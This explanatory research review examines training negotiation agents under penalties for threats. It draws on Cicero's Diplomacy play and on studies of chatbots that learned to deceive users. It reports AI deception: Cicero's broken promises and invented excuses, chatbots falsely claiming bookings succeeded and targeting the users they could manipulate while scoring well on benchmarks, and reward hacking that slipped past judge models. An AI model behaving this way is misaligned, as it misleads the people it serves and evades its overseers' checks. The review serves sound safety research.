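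The researchers tested many pairs of thresholds against six Sanctioning Agents, with over 40,000 games for each pair. The best Learned Deviators had these results:

| | Mutual Proposal | Propose-Choose |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Wins compared with each Sanctioning Agent | 1.7% more | 1.0% more |
| Average turn of the breach | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of games with a breach | 101 turns | 110 turns |
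| Games with a breach that it won | 53.1% | 52.6% |

The remaining advantage is small. If every game had a winner, 1.7% more wins would mean winning about 14.5% of games, compared with 14.2% for each Sanctioning Agent.

Retaliation therefore made broken contracts rare, but the few that remained came when the agent breaking them had a lot to gain. A trainer who counted only the number of breaches would miss this. However, the 53% win rate doesn't measure how much the breaches helped, because the Learned Deviator waits until its opponents are in a poor position to respond, and it may already be winning by then.

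The arrangement is also not fully stable. A Sanctioning Agent that attacks a contract-breaker may pass up moves that would improve its own position more, while players who stay out of the fight also benefit when the contract-breaker is weakened. If the agents kept learning to win, some might stop punishing or start breaking contracts themselves. Kramár and colleagues examined both possibilities and concluded that a population of Sanctioning Agents is only close to an equilibrium, the point at which no agent would gain by changing its behavior. Learning was frozen in the main experiments, so the agents could not learn to stop punishing.

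Because a game of Diplomacy ends, a player who breaks an agreement near the end faces little retaliation. A buyer who will never meet the seller again similarly has little to fear. Kramár and colleagues suggest that repeated games against the same opponents, or a record of each player's past conduct, would give agents more reason to cooperate.

### Tying messages to planned moves

Cicero, a Diplomacy agent from Meta, negotiates with people in ordinary English. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022) entered it anonymously in 40 online games against 82 people, as described in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents. The developers tried to keep its messages honest, mainly because players who catch someone lying tend to stop cooperating with them.

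Cicero has two main parts. A planning program, trained partly by reinforcement learning, predicts what the other players will do and chooses Cicero's moves. A language model then writes messages to fit those moves. If Cicero plans to move a fleet into Belgium, the language model receives that plan before it writes to France.

To train the language model, the team needed to know which moves each message in its collection of human games announced. The moves players then made were an unreliable guide, because players who lied made different moves from the ones they had announced. A language model trained on messages paired with those moves would learn to write the same lies. The team therefore trained another model to infer the announced moves from the conversation, and left out turns in which a player had probably lied.

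Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022) explain in the paper's supplement how they found those turns. They calculated how likely someone was to open the next turn with a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn," and removed the 5% of turns where this was most likely. They used the remaining turns, the "truthful" training data often mentioned in descriptions of Cicero, to train the labeling model to match words with moves. The messages that Cicero's language model learned to imitate could still include lies.

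In 126 game situations, experts judged 93% of the language model's messages consistent with its plan, compared with 83% for a version that was given the board positions but not the plan.

Cicero also filtered its messages before sending them. One filter blocked messages that made the planned move seem less likely. Brown and colleagues tested it on 1,013 messages, 20 of which contradicted the plan. It caught 13 of those (65%) and wrongly blocked about 240 of the others (24%). If a detector like this were used as a training penalty, it would mostly punish harmless messages. These mistakes matter less in a filter because the agent can write another message.

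A developer could filter threats in the same way, without further training. But Cicero's language model learned by imitation, so nothing rewarded it for finding wordings that the filters would miss. An agent that continued reinforcement learning with a threat filter in place might learn to veil its threats, as it might under a penalty.

Brown and colleagues describe no filter for threats. Their filter for abusive language had to allow messages such as "Let's attack France," which are a normal part of the game. A message like "Leave Belgium or I'll attack you" could pass every filter they describe if it fit the agent's plan.

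### Honest when sent

A promise can fail either because the speaker never intended to keep it or because the speaker meant it and later changed plans. Cicero's design mostly addresses the first problem, and only for moves on the current turn.

Cicero revised its plan every time it sent or received a message, and at the end of the turn it played the latest version. A promise could therefore match the plan when Cicero made it but contradict a later version, and nothing in the design required Cicero to tell the other player about the change. Promises about later turns were even less connected to its plans, because the planning program chose moves only for the current turn. For later turns, the language model received moves from a program that imitated people.

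Telling the truth about a planned attack would also help the victim prepare for it. To prevent this, Cicero had another filter that estimated how each possible message would affect its position and blocked the most damaging ones. According to Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Cicero, when Cicero planned to betray someone, the filter rejected its honest messages, so Cicero stopped writing to that player (quoted in Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026, *AI Finds A Way*).

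On the next turn, Cicero would often apologize and claim that it hadn't seen the player's message in time and would otherwise have changed its orders. Zijlstra thinks it copied this excuse from people, who often use it after a silence. He recalls that it worked surprisingly well, at least the first time with a given player. The excuse was a lie about the past, so a check against planned moves could not catch it. This is an expert's recollection rather than a count, but it shows how restricting one kind of lie can leave room for another.

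Agents can also mislead without writing anything. Zijlstra describes a game against Diplodocus, a Meta agent for the version of Diplomacy without messages. Diplodocus repeatedly ordered its units to support his, which served no tactical purpose but looked like an offer of friendship. When he began to cooperate and left himself slightly exposed, it immediately attacked.

### Cicero's broken promises

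Bakhtin and colleagues described Cicero as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners." In *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) dispute this with examples from its games. In one, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised to defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that they could attack.

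A change of plan can't easily explain this, because Cicero had arranged the attack before it made the promise. Cicero's design checked messages mainly against the current turn's moves, so it may have missed a promise about what Cicero would do if someone invaded. The promise was still deceptive, even if this gap in the design explains it.

In the same game, Cicero agreed with England to keep an area free of troops, and soon afterward proposed to Germany that they attack England. Here the agreement might have been sincere. Park and colleagues also describe a lie that had nothing to do with moves. After a ten-minute outage, Cicero told a player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

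Park and colleagues quote one of Cicero's developers as saying that it would never intentionally backstab. These examples disprove that claim, which is the strongest made about Cicero. They don't show how often Cicero deceived people, because Park and colleagues selected the examples from the transcripts.

In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) used software to extract the moves that players promised in their messages and compare them with the moves those players made. The study covered 24 new Diplomacy games, each with two to four human players and copies of Cicero in the other places.

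| Sender | Recipient | Messages | Flagged as broken promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero | Person | 6,960 | 53 (0.76%) |
| Cicero | Cicero | 13,319 | 77 (0.58%) |
| Person | Cicero | 5,151 | 63 (1.2%) |
| Person | Person | 2,276 | 35 (1.5%) |

By this measure, Cicero's messages contained broken promises about half as often as people's did, but each copy of Cicero sent almost twice as many messages. The software flagged an average of 1.3 broken promises per game for each copy of Cicero and 1.4 for each person.

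About half of those flags were probably wrong. Experts checked 4,792 messages and found 28 deceptive ones. The software had caught 20 of them and wrongly flagged 19 others. An agent that writes more messages also gets more false flags. If the software made mistakes equally often with both kinds of player, the corrected averages would be about 0.7 broken promises per game for Cicero and 1.4 for a person. This supports a modest version of Meta's claim, that Cicero was more honest than its human opponents about specific moves.

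The software could not detect a false offer of friendship, a misleading silence or an invented excuse, so the comparison leaves out some of the tactics that Cicero's restrictions allowed. The software also counted sincere promises that a player later broke. In one case, a person agreed to keep Burgundy clear, marked the message as truthful, and then moved there.

Although Cicero was more reliable, players suspected it of lying more often. They knew that machines were taking part, and they marked 14.4% of its messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of those from other people. Most of these suspicions were probably mistaken. In a sample that experts checked, they agreed with the players on only five of the 289 messages marked as lies.

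Cicero's victories are also weak evidence that honest negotiation helps an agent win. It won 20 of the 24 games, but Wongkamjan and colleagues attribute this to tactics. In 180 games between copies of Cicero, the copies that could talk normally had no statistically significant advantage over those that sent random messages from old games. An honesty restriction may hurt an agent's performance more in a price negotiation, where words have more influence on the result.

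### Diplomacy with newer models

General-purpose language models can now play Diplomacy from written instructions, without the game-specific training that Cicero required. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) found in *Democratizing Diplomacy* that such models made promises and betrayed each other.

They also tested which kinds of message persuade a hostile player. A model playing Turkey had one round of negotiation to improve its relations with six enemies, all run by Mistral-Small, a small model. Lies and sincere apologies worked much better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy. An agent trained to win against players like these would have a clear incentive to lie, although it could also use sincere apologies as an honest alternative. None of the methods was a threat, so the experiment doesn't show what a trainer would give up by penalizing threats.

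*Should I Trust You?* (2025) describes a detector that identifies proposals that are likely to be deceptive based on what a player stands to gain. It uses Cicero's estimates of how moves affect the game. This kind of evidence could also help identify threats, since it doesn't depend on hostile wording.

Counting tactics from the words alone remains difficult. Li and colleagues' labels for Diplomacy messages include a category for plans, thoughts and goals about moves. A threat such as "I'll attack Munich if you enter Burgundy" would probably be in the same category as thousands of harmless plans.

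### Threats that enforce agreements

Penalizing every threat would discourage an agent from making threats like "If you break our truce, I'll attack you." Yet the prospect of this kind of retaliation made the Learned Deviator keep nearly all of its contracts.

The agents in Kramár and colleagues' experiments could not threaten retaliation in words, because they could negotiate only by proposing and choosing contracts. The Learned Deviator's thresholds came from tens of thousands of games in which Sanctioning Agents retaliated without warning. A person who meets an agent once has no such experience, so retaliation may deter them only if they are told about it. If a trainer penalized the announcement but not the retaliation, the agent might learn to attack without warning, and the other player would be harmed without having had a reason to avoid it.

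An agent that never retaliates may also invite lies. In Wongkamjan and colleagues' games, people marked 273 of their messages to Cicero as lies, and 45 of their messages to other people. Per message, they lied to Cicero more than two and a half times as often as they lied to each other. The researchers suggest that people believed Cicero didn't hold grudges, though some may have felt less guilty about lying to a machine.

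A ban on threats would need no exception for refusing future deals. "If you break our truce, I'll never make another deal with you" leaves the other player no worse off than if the talks had never begun, so it isn't a threat by the baseline that suits most trading. Binary Negotiators, the weaker of Kramár and colleagues' two defenses, respond to a breach this way, so the ban would still allow them.

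To allow the stronger defense as well, a trainer would need to distinguish threats that deter breaches from threats that extract concessions. Learning agents can discover both forms of pressure. Dharna and colleagues describe experiments with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose each round whether to cooperate or defect. In a common version, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

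Agents that learned independently kept defecting. Agents trained with LOLA, a method that accounts for how an agent's moves affect what its opponent learns, discovered tit-for-tat. This strategy starts by cooperating and defects only after the other player has defected. Agents trained with a later method, M-FOS, discovered extortion.

One extortionate strategy cooperates in only 7 of every 11 rounds, on average, with a partner who always cooperates. It earns 3.7 points per round and the partner earns 1.9. The partner still has a reason to accept this, because defecting every time would earn only 1. Both tit-for-tat and extortion punish defection, so you can't tell from a single act of punishment which strategy an agent is using. They differ in how they treat a partner who complies: with tit-for-tat, a partner who always cooperates earns 3 points per round.

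This suggests asking a judge model whether the speaker would get anything it wasn't already owed if the counterpart complied. Except where noted in the table, the examples assume that the bicycle buyer has paid 75 and the seller has agreed to deliver by Friday.

| Message from the buyer | What the buyer gets if the seller complies | Result of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| "If the bicycle isn't here by Friday, I'll dispute the payment." | The delivery it was owed | Allowed |
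| "Take 70, or I'll file a complaint against your shop." (before any sale) | A lower price | Penalized |
| "You delivered a day late. Refund 30, or I'll report you." | Probably more than the delay was worth | Penalized, if the judge can value the delay |
| "You promised to be fair. Come down to 70, or I'll report you for breaking your word." (before any sale) | A lower price | Penalized, unless the judge accepts the vague promise as an agreement |
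| "Deliver by Friday, or I'll smash your windows." | The delivery it was owed | Allowed |
| "You agreed to 65. Deliver, or I'll file that complaint." (after using the complaint to get the price) | The delivery it was owed | Allowed |

The rule handles the first two cases correctly, but the last two show that it isn't enough. The trainer also has to limit the retaliation, perhaps to remedies that the law or the contract provides. A Sanctioning Agent would violate a strict limit, since it punishes one breach for the rest of the game. The judge must also check how the parties reached their agreement, or an agent could extract a concession with one threat and enforce it with another.

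The agent can also exploit an exception for enforcement. If an open threat gives the buyer a U of 0.6, the judge flags it 90% of the time, and λ is 0.2, the buyer's average reward is 0.6 − 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.42. If the buyer first gets the seller to promise to "be fair" and then presents the same threat as enforcement, it keeps the full 0.6 whenever the judge accepts the excuse. Reinforcement learning would therefore favor getting vague promises from the seller and then accusing it of bad faith.

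The safest exception to a penalty on threats would cover only agreements that software can check. Kramár and colleagues' contracts listed the permitted moves, so it was always clear whether an agent had broken a contract. A sales contract that states a price, a quantity and a delivery date is nearly as easy to check, but a promise to be fair is not. The trainer could require the agent to name the term it wants to enforce and allow the threat only if the record contains that term.

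Many trainers won't need an exception for threats that enforce an agreement. In a typical bargaining simulation, the episode ends as soon as the two sides agree on a price, so there is nothing left to enforce and the trainer can penalize every threat. An exception may be needed when an agent also handles deliveries and payments, or negotiates with the same supplier every month.

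## Checking whether the agent moved to other forms of pressure

An agent that issues fewer ultimatums after training may have switched to other forms of pressure. As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published an experiment that penalized threats, ultimatums or coercive language in a trained negotiator, so the available evidence is indirect. It comes from a hotel-price negotiator whose trainers penalized other faults, and from chatbots that didn't bargain.

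### The hotel-price negotiator

The closest case is Fliggy's hotel-price agent in *Teaching LLM to be Persuasive*. Its training penalized several faults but not threats, and the researchers didn't count its tactics before and after training. They did track how persuasive it was, and scores from a separate judge model rose by about 14 points, or roughly 30%, during training. In a live trial of 9,653 conversations, the agent completed 25.3% of its price-cutting tasks, compared with 19.3% for the older system.

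If Fliggy started deducting points for ultimatums, the agent could switch to claims about competitors, which its training already appears to reward. In one example from the training data, a hotel manager has just refused a price cut, and two possible replies both ask for 152 yuan. The reply marked as better also says that nearby hotels are lowering their prices. A reward model trained on pairs like this will tend to favor claims about competitors, whether or not the agent knows anything about them.

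When staff notice a new fault in live calls, Fliggy adds a rule or edits the judge's instructions. That works for a forbidden word, which anyone can spot in a transcript, but an invented competitor looks like ordinary sales talk unless the reader knows what information the agent had.

### Chatbots that stopped lying about bookings

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives a clear early example of substitution. In one of its tasks, a user asks a chatbot to book something, such as a flight. The chatbot tries a booking tool, which returns an error. The user can't see the error, only what the chatbot writes.

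Another language model played the user and rated the chatbot's replies. After each batch of conversations, training made replies with especially good ratings more likely and those with especially bad ratings less likely. The simulated user tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted the error, so the chatbot learned to avoid admitting it. Sometimes it lied that the booking had gone through, or carried on as if it hadn't tried to book yet. Other times it cast doubt on the trip, for example by asking whether the user really wanted to go to New York in this weather.

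The researchers then had a second model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and veto the harmful ones before training. They tried four designs:

| Filter | What the judge received | What happened to a vetoed conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | A general instruction to identify harmful behavior | Training left it out |
| Constitution | A set of written principles | Training left it out |
| 5-point | A scale of harm from 1 to 5, with a veto above 2 | Training left it out |
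| Negative training | The same instruction as the normal filter | Training used it as an example of what to avoid |

The filters often reduced harmful behavior, but none was clearly the best across the study's tasks, and the benefits of the 5-point scale and negative training didn't add up when the two were combined. In the booking task, filtering could stop the chatbot from learning to claim falsely that a booking had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead. Williams and colleagues consider this harder to detect, and it probably is, because a traveler with no ticket will eventually discover the lie, while one who decided to stay home may never suspect anything.

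Negative training is the closest of the four to a penalty, because it discourages vetoed behavior in addition to withholding reward for it. But it can only discourage what the judge vetoes, and the judge often failed to recognize the subtler behavior in this task. The chatbot was already steering some users away from booking before the researchers added any filter, so someone who had read those conversations could have predicted the replacement behavior and told the judge to look for it.

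A better judge wouldn't have fully solved the problem. In two other tasks, where users wanted encouragement for harmful plans or agreement with their political views, the judge removed most of the harmful replies, but the chatbot still learned to write them consistently from borderline examples that the judge had let through. A negotiation agent could learn in the same way from messages that stop just short of an ultimatum.

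Williams and colleagues also added general safety data to the training, in the form of example replies labeled as good or bad. This had little effect on the harmful behavior, even when safety data made up 75% of the training examples. It did improve the chatbot's scores on public benchmarks for toxic language and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Those benchmarks had often failed to detect the harm even without the safety data, so adding it made a harmful model look safer.

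One reason benchmarks miss such behavior is that a model can reserve it for the people it works on. When only 2% of simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognize them from details about their character and behaved well with everyone else. Its benchmark scores were no different from the original model's. A negotiation agent might likewise pressure only sellers who give in easily. If it took an extra 20 from 2% of bicycle sellers, the average loss across all sellers would be only 0.4, which a trainer could easily mistake for noise.

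These experiments mostly used an 8-billion-parameter model from 2024 with simulated users, though harmful behavior also emerged in models of up to 27 billion parameters. They show that substitution can happen, but not how often to expect it in a current negotiation agent.

### Adding penalties as new habits appear

A fixed list of penalties can't include a tactic that nobody has thought of. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, tried updating the list during training. They trained a model to write either replies to counseling patients or short stories. Its main reward came from a reward model trained on human choices between pairs of responses to predict which ones people would prefer. Models trained on such scores tend to learn tricks that raise the score without improving the writing.

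Their method, Dynalize, looks for those tricks while training continues:

1. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent responses, two from each of 16 groups. It sees their scores and which ones beat the average for their group.
2. It looks for faults in the higher-scoring responses and writes a description of each one. A fault must appear in at least two groups.
3. A further check rejects any description that overlaps with an existing penalty. At most one new penalty joins the list each time.
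4. A smaller judge model checks every response against the whole list. The response loses 0.5 points for each fault.
5. A penalty leaves the list when none of the responses in a step triggers it.

With this kind of reward model, a 0.5-point lead raises the chance that people prefer a response from 50% to 62%. Baldo and colleagues didn't divide the rewards by their standard deviation within each group, so a penalty counted the same in every group.

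In counseling, the method produced 20 penalties over 200 steps. Rare faults, such as reassuring patients that an exercise wouldn't be a burden, disappeared within a few steps of being penalized. Common faults, such as asking several questions at once or telling patients what they had realized before the patients said it, became much less frequent but continued at low rates until the end.

Penalizing some tricks evidently didn't make the model less inclined to use others, which kept becoming more common until a penalty covered them. Without penalties, the share of counseling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. With Dynalize, it rose in the same way at first, even though the list already contained other penalties, and stopped rising only when a penalty explicitly covered such openings.

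The list of penalties also shows signs of substitution. Five of the 20 concern explanations the patient didn't ask for, and they were added at steps 25, 57, 102, 162 and 177. They describe slightly different versions, such as citing research before suggesting an activity, explaining why a symptom matters, or narrating how a technique works. The model may have moved from one kind of lecture to the next, or it may have kept the same habit while the penalty writer described it in new ways. Baldo and colleagues didn't test which happened.

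In the story-writing task, a penalty on excessive length was added to the list at step 25, later removed, and added again at step 45. A trainer who removes a penalty on threats once the threats stop should therefore keep counting threats.

By the end of training, more than 90% of counseling replies from the model trained without penalties had at least one of the listed faults, and its replies averaged over four each. The penalized model averaged fewer than two. The judge that counted these faults had also applied the penalties, so part of the difference could come from the penalized model learning to write faults that this judge overlooks.

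The quality scores are better evidence that the model improved, since the penalty judge had no part in them:

| Task and scale | Stage of training | Without penalties | With Dynalize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counseling (1 to 6) | Best point | 3.69 | 3.92 |
| | Late in training | 3.39 | 3.84 |
| Stories (0 to 100) | Best point | 58.9 | 62.1 |
| | Late in training | 56.0 | 60.8 |

The model that graded these responses had also written the penalties, so Baldo and colleagues had two other models grade the same counseling conversations. Both found at least as large an advantage for Dynalize late in training. The biggest improvement was in how natural and unrepetitive the replies were, which is what many of the penalties targeted. The researchers compared Dynalize with training that used no penalties, so the results don't show how much of the gain a good fixed list of penalties would have produced.

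They also tried to repair the reward model by adding about 15,000 pairs in which the better response had none of the listed faults and the worse one had at least one. A model trained on the new scores still exploited them, mostly in new ways. This gives trainers of negotiation agents reason to expect new tactics after every correction and to keep looking for them.

### What changes when the agent bargains

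In both sets of experiments, the reward was an opinion, and the unwanted behavior raised that opinion without helping the user, so removing the behavior could improve the result. A negotiator's reward, however, is its share of the surplus, and an ultimatum that gets the bicycle for 70 does save the buyer money. The better quality scores in counseling are therefore no reason to expect a penalized negotiator to get better deals. The negotiator also has more to gain from finding a substitute for ultimatums, because the money it used to win with them is still available.

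On the other hand, a counterpart can refuse. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) introduces a benchmark in which agents negotiate refunds, bills and sales for a client against a scripted opponent. From the fifth turn on, the opponent leaves if it receives two proposals in a row far beyond anything it could accept. A simple test program that never conceded lost 97% of its negotiations this way. The exact figure depends on Liu's rule, but the trained buyer described earlier also drove sellers away with low opening offers.

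An agent that replaces threats with extreme offers or endless repetition risks losing the deal, because the other side can refuse. Inventing a competing offer is much less risky, since a seller who doesn't believe the claim will usually just keep bargaining. An agent penalized for threats is therefore more likely to turn to unverifiable claims like this than to extreme offers, which fits the earlier prediction that moderate penalties favor veiled ultimatums.

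Substitution is also easier to measure in bargaining because a simulation records every offer and both reservation prices. By comparison, nobody can say exactly how much a user loses by being talked out of a trip.

### Listing the substitutes before training

The trainer should write down the likely substitutes before the penalized agent exists. Otherwise it is tempting to count only the tactics that happened to decline. For the bicycle buyer, the list might look like this:

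| Form of pressure | Example | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Veiled threat | "My cousin inspects shops like yours, as it happens." | A judge model reads the conversation |
| Invented deadline | "I have to decide by six." | Compare the claim with the buyer's instructions |
| Invented rival | "The shop across the road wants 68." | Compare the claim with the buyer's instructions |
| Repeated demand | Four bids of 70 in a row | Read the log of offers |
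| Extreme offer | An opening bid of 20 | Compare the bid with the seller's cost |
| Stalling | No movement until the last round | Read the log of offers |

Stalling belongs on the list because delay can work as a threat when a deal loses value over time. In Chang's interpretation, agents in one set of simulations settled quickly because each was responding to the other's ability to drag out the talks and shrink what they had to divide.

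Some of these tactics are easier to count if the agent has to record its claims. In a salary negotiation from *The Point of No Return* (2026), a job candidate can accept an offer, reject it, or reject it while claiming to have a higher one. A candidate who makes the claim must also enter the rival salary in a separate field, so software can compare it with the candidate's real offers. But explicitly offering this option may encourage lying, so a test for substitution would be better if the agent wrote freely and another program extracted the claims.

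The tactics that depend on wording need to be counted by a judge model that wasn't used in training, preferably one from a different model family. Over thousands of negotiations, the agent has learned what the training judge doesn't flag, so that judge's count could be low even if the agent uses these tactics often. The new judge should score the penalized agent and a reward-only agent without being told which is which.

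The trainer should first check that this judge can recognize subtle or calmly worded threats. The code behind *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) generates threats for a bargaining scenario between an airport and an airline, with settings that make them subtle or obvious and calm or aggressive. A trainer could mix such threats into ordinary dialogues and see which combinations of settings the judge misses.

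No list of pressure tactics will be complete, so Dynalize's method of reading high-scoring responses could help if the trainer uses it only for measurement. A language model would read the penalized agent's most profitable negotiations and describe any pressure that isn't on the list. Using these descriptions directly in the reward would be riskier than in counseling, because the model might label any winning tactic as pressure, including a sensible low opening offer.

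The test also needs a setting where the agent has something to threaten, such as the billing disputes in Liu's benchmark. In one of them, an internet company had offered a $140 credit, and a Gemma 4 model with no special training in negotiation asked for $165. The model added that its client would file a complaint with the state if they couldn't agree on at least $145. That was the client's secret minimum, and the company settled at exactly $145. The company is scripted to exploit any limit the agent reveals, so this client would have done better without the threat.

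### Measuring what the counterpart loses

The trainer should also measure how much the counterpart gains in an average negotiation, because counts of tactics don't show how much the counterpart loses to each one. Failed talks should count as zero and sales below the seller's cost as losses. The trainer should then compare the averages for the penalized and reward-only agents.

Alongside the average, the trainer should report separate figures for different kinds of counterpart, including ones that give in easily, ones that call bluffs and ones the agent never met in training. An agent may pressure only a small group, as the chatbot that targeted 2% of its users did. A test with 500 randomly chosen sellers would include only about ten from a group that size, so the trainer should deliberately add more of them.

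A low gain for the seller doesn't prove that the buyer used improper pressure, because the buyer may have noticed the worn tires and argued well. To find out why sellers concede, the trainer has to change the agent's words while keeping its offers the same.

### Replaying the offers in neutral words

Researchers have separated offers from wording for years. *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* (2018) split an agent into a part that chose the next bargaining move and a part that turned it into a sentence. In *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a program fixes the counterpart's decision and price before a language model writes the message. The program also specifies whether the message should sound ready to compromise, firm or urgent, and whether it should be polite or tense.

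A trainer can use the same separation to test a finished agent. Suppose the bicycle buyer writes, "The shop across the road wants 68, so 70 is generous. I should get going." The trainer saves the conversation up to that point and has another model prepare three versions of the message, all offering 70:

- **Pressure kept:** The message has new wording but the same claims and the same hint about leaving.
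- **Neutral tone:** It keeps the claim about the other shop and drops the hint.
- **Neutral content:** It contains only the offer and any true reasons for it, such as the worn tires.

The seller answers each version many times from the same saved conversation. Comparing the first two versions shows the effect of the hint, and comparing the last two shows the effect of the false claim. The version that keeps the pressure is a control, because rewriting alone might change the seller's answer by making the message longer or more polite. If the seller accepts the pressured version 60% of the time and the neutral one 50% of the time, the trainer would need nearly 400 replies to each to detect the difference reliably.

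Testing single messages misses pressure that builds up over several turns. To test for it, the trainer can run whole negotiations in which the rewriting model puts each of the agent's messages into neutral language before the seller sees it. The agent still chooses its own offers, but it may change them in response to the seller's new answers, so the trainer should check how far the offers changed before attributing the result to wording.

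The seller in these tests must react to language. *TERMS-Bench* and Liu's benchmark both use scripted counterparts that ignore tone, so neutral wording would not change their concessions even if it would strongly affect a person's.

Liu's results are more informative about the other side of the table, where 17 language models faced pressure from the script. The script used several tactics in otherwise identical situations, and Liu measured how often each model reached the right outcome without exceeding its authority or revealing secrets:

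| Tactic used against the model | What changed | Change in success rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| False urgency | Words only | 0 |
| False claim of a legal or policy limit | Words only | +1 |
| Extreme opening and slow concessions | Offers | −7 |
| Stonewalling | Words and offers | −9 |

Of these tactics, stonewalling is the closest to a false ultimatum. When the script played a private buyer or seller, it called an offer final and then gave way after two firm refusals. Stonewalling also changed how the script conceded, so we can't tell how much of the 9-point drop came from the word "final" itself. None of the tactics was a threat, and the success rate doesn't measure price. Still, these results suggest that offers put more pressure on language models than urgent wording does. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* similarly found that aggressive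 openings followed by measured concessions beat accommodating strategies in a contest among five leading models.

The experiments on anger and implied threats suggest that people may react differently, so an agent that will bargain with people needs at least a small replay test with human sellers.

Tone is also an unreliable guide to what an agent is demanding, because an agent can soften its message without asking for less. In *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic*, agents wrote a private note and a public message every turn, each with its own bid for road space. The note and the message had the same attitude in only 44.5% of turns, but the two bids were often identical even when the attitudes differed.

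### Reading the results

Suppose the reward-only bicycle buyer leaves sellers with an average gain of 11, and neutral wording raises this to 18. Its words are then worth about 7 to it. Now suppose a penalty nearly eliminates its open ultimatums. These hypothetical results would mean quite different things:

| Seller's average gain, agent's own words | Seller's average gain, neutral words | Likely explanation |
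|---|---|---|
| 12 | 18 | The agent moved the pressure into other wording |
| 12 | 12 | The agent now gets its results through its offers |
| 12 | 15 | It uses both |
| 18 | 18 | It dropped the pressure and kept making similar offers |

If the agent's wording still costs sellers 6, the penalty has achieved very little, and the judge's counts should show which tactic replaced the threats and ultimatums. The trainer can then add that tactic to the penalty and repeat the test. If the judge finds nothing on the list, the agent is using a form of pressure that nobody anticipated. The trainer can look for it in the messages whose neutral versions changed the seller's answer most.

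A result of 12 with either wording is ambiguous. The agent may have learned to open low and concede slowly, which most owners would consider ordinary bargaining. Or it may be repeating one extreme demand until some sellers give in and the rest leave. A trainer can tell which by checking the deal rate and the log of offers. A trainer who objects to the repeated demands can limit them with a rule about offers, which software can enforce without interpreting language.

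The judge may also report many more invented rivals while the replay shows no effect on sellers. In that case the agent is trying a substitute that doesn't work on these sellers. The claims are false and could still work on others, so the trainer has reason to penalize them before they do.

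## Checking whether the agent became a weaker bargainer

An agent that gives up threats and false ultimatums without replacing them will often earn less for its owner. It may have lost only the money it previously won by bluffing, or it may also have become worse at things the owner still wants, such as opening low, refusing bad offers and noticing which terms the other side cares about. The trainer has to work out how much of the drop in earnings comes from each cause.

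### What the owner loses and the seller gains

Suppose the reward-only bicycle buyer pays 70 on average and closes 80% of its negotiations. After training with the penalty, it pays 80 and closes 96%. In this invented example, each side's return is its average share of the surplus, with failed negotiations counted as zero:

| | Reward-only buyer | Penalized buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer's share in completed deals | 75% | 50% |
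| Deal rate | 80% | 96% |
| Buyer's return | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Seller's return | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| Total | 0.80 | 0.96 |

The owner's return falls by a fifth. Paying higher prices lowers it by about 0.22, and closing more deals raises it by about 0.10. As in the first bicycle example, the return would not have fallen if the average price had been 75.

The two sides' combined payoff rises because fewer sales fail. A marketplace that serves both buyers and sellers would therefore probably prefer the penalized agent, though an owner who can choose between agents might not.

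These numbers don't show whether the penalized buyer bargains badly. An even split is a respectable result for a buyer that doesn't bluff, but a poor one if most sellers would have accepted 70 from any buyer that calmly kept asking.

### A penalty on misleading the listener

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, come closest to measuring how much a penalty like this reduces an agent's performance. They penalized deception rather than threats or ultimatums, and reported both how deceptive the model remained and how well it performed its task.

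The study covered four kinds of conversation. A seller tries to persuade a buyer to visit a house, a nutritionist advises a patient on how to have more energy, a charity worker asks someone to donate part of a $2 bonus, and two negotiators divide books, hats and balls. In each one, the speaker knows facts that the listener doesn't. For example, the house seller knows whether the house is big, whether it has a garage, basement and backyard, and whether the neighborhood is quiet. The seller can tell the truth about each feature, lie about it or leave it out.

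The researchers compared five measures of deception. Twenty people rated 60 of the dialogues, 15 from each task, and the last column shows how closely each measure followed their ratings:

| Measure | What it records | What it can get wrong | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception count | The share of messages that a judge model calls deceptive | Misses bad news that the speaker leaves out | 0.67 |
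| Deception rating | The judge's rating of each message from 1 to 5 | Misses cautious wording that still misleads | 0.58 |
| Falsehood count | The share of messages with false information | Misses accurate statements that mislead | 0.61 |
| Deceptive regret | How far the listener's beliefs move | Counts a move toward the truth as deception | 0.74 |
| Belief misalignment | How much further from the truth the beliefs end up | Misses lies that the listener doesn't believe | 0.79 |

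Belief misalignment, which Abdulhai and colleagues introduced, is

M = (‖φ − bₙ‖₁ − ‖φ − b₀‖₁) / n

Here φ lists the facts, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The listener's beliefs are b₀ before the conversation and bₙ after the speaker's n messages, both taken from a language model's output. The double bars add up the differences, so for yes-or-no beliefs they count how many facts the listener has wrong. In one example, a buyer starts out wrong about two features of a house and an honest seller corrects both over three messages, so M is (0 − 2)/3, or about −0.67.

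The correlation of 0.79 is good, but it is based on only 60 dialogues. The true correlation is plausibly between about 0.67 and 0.87, a range that includes the result for deceptive regret.

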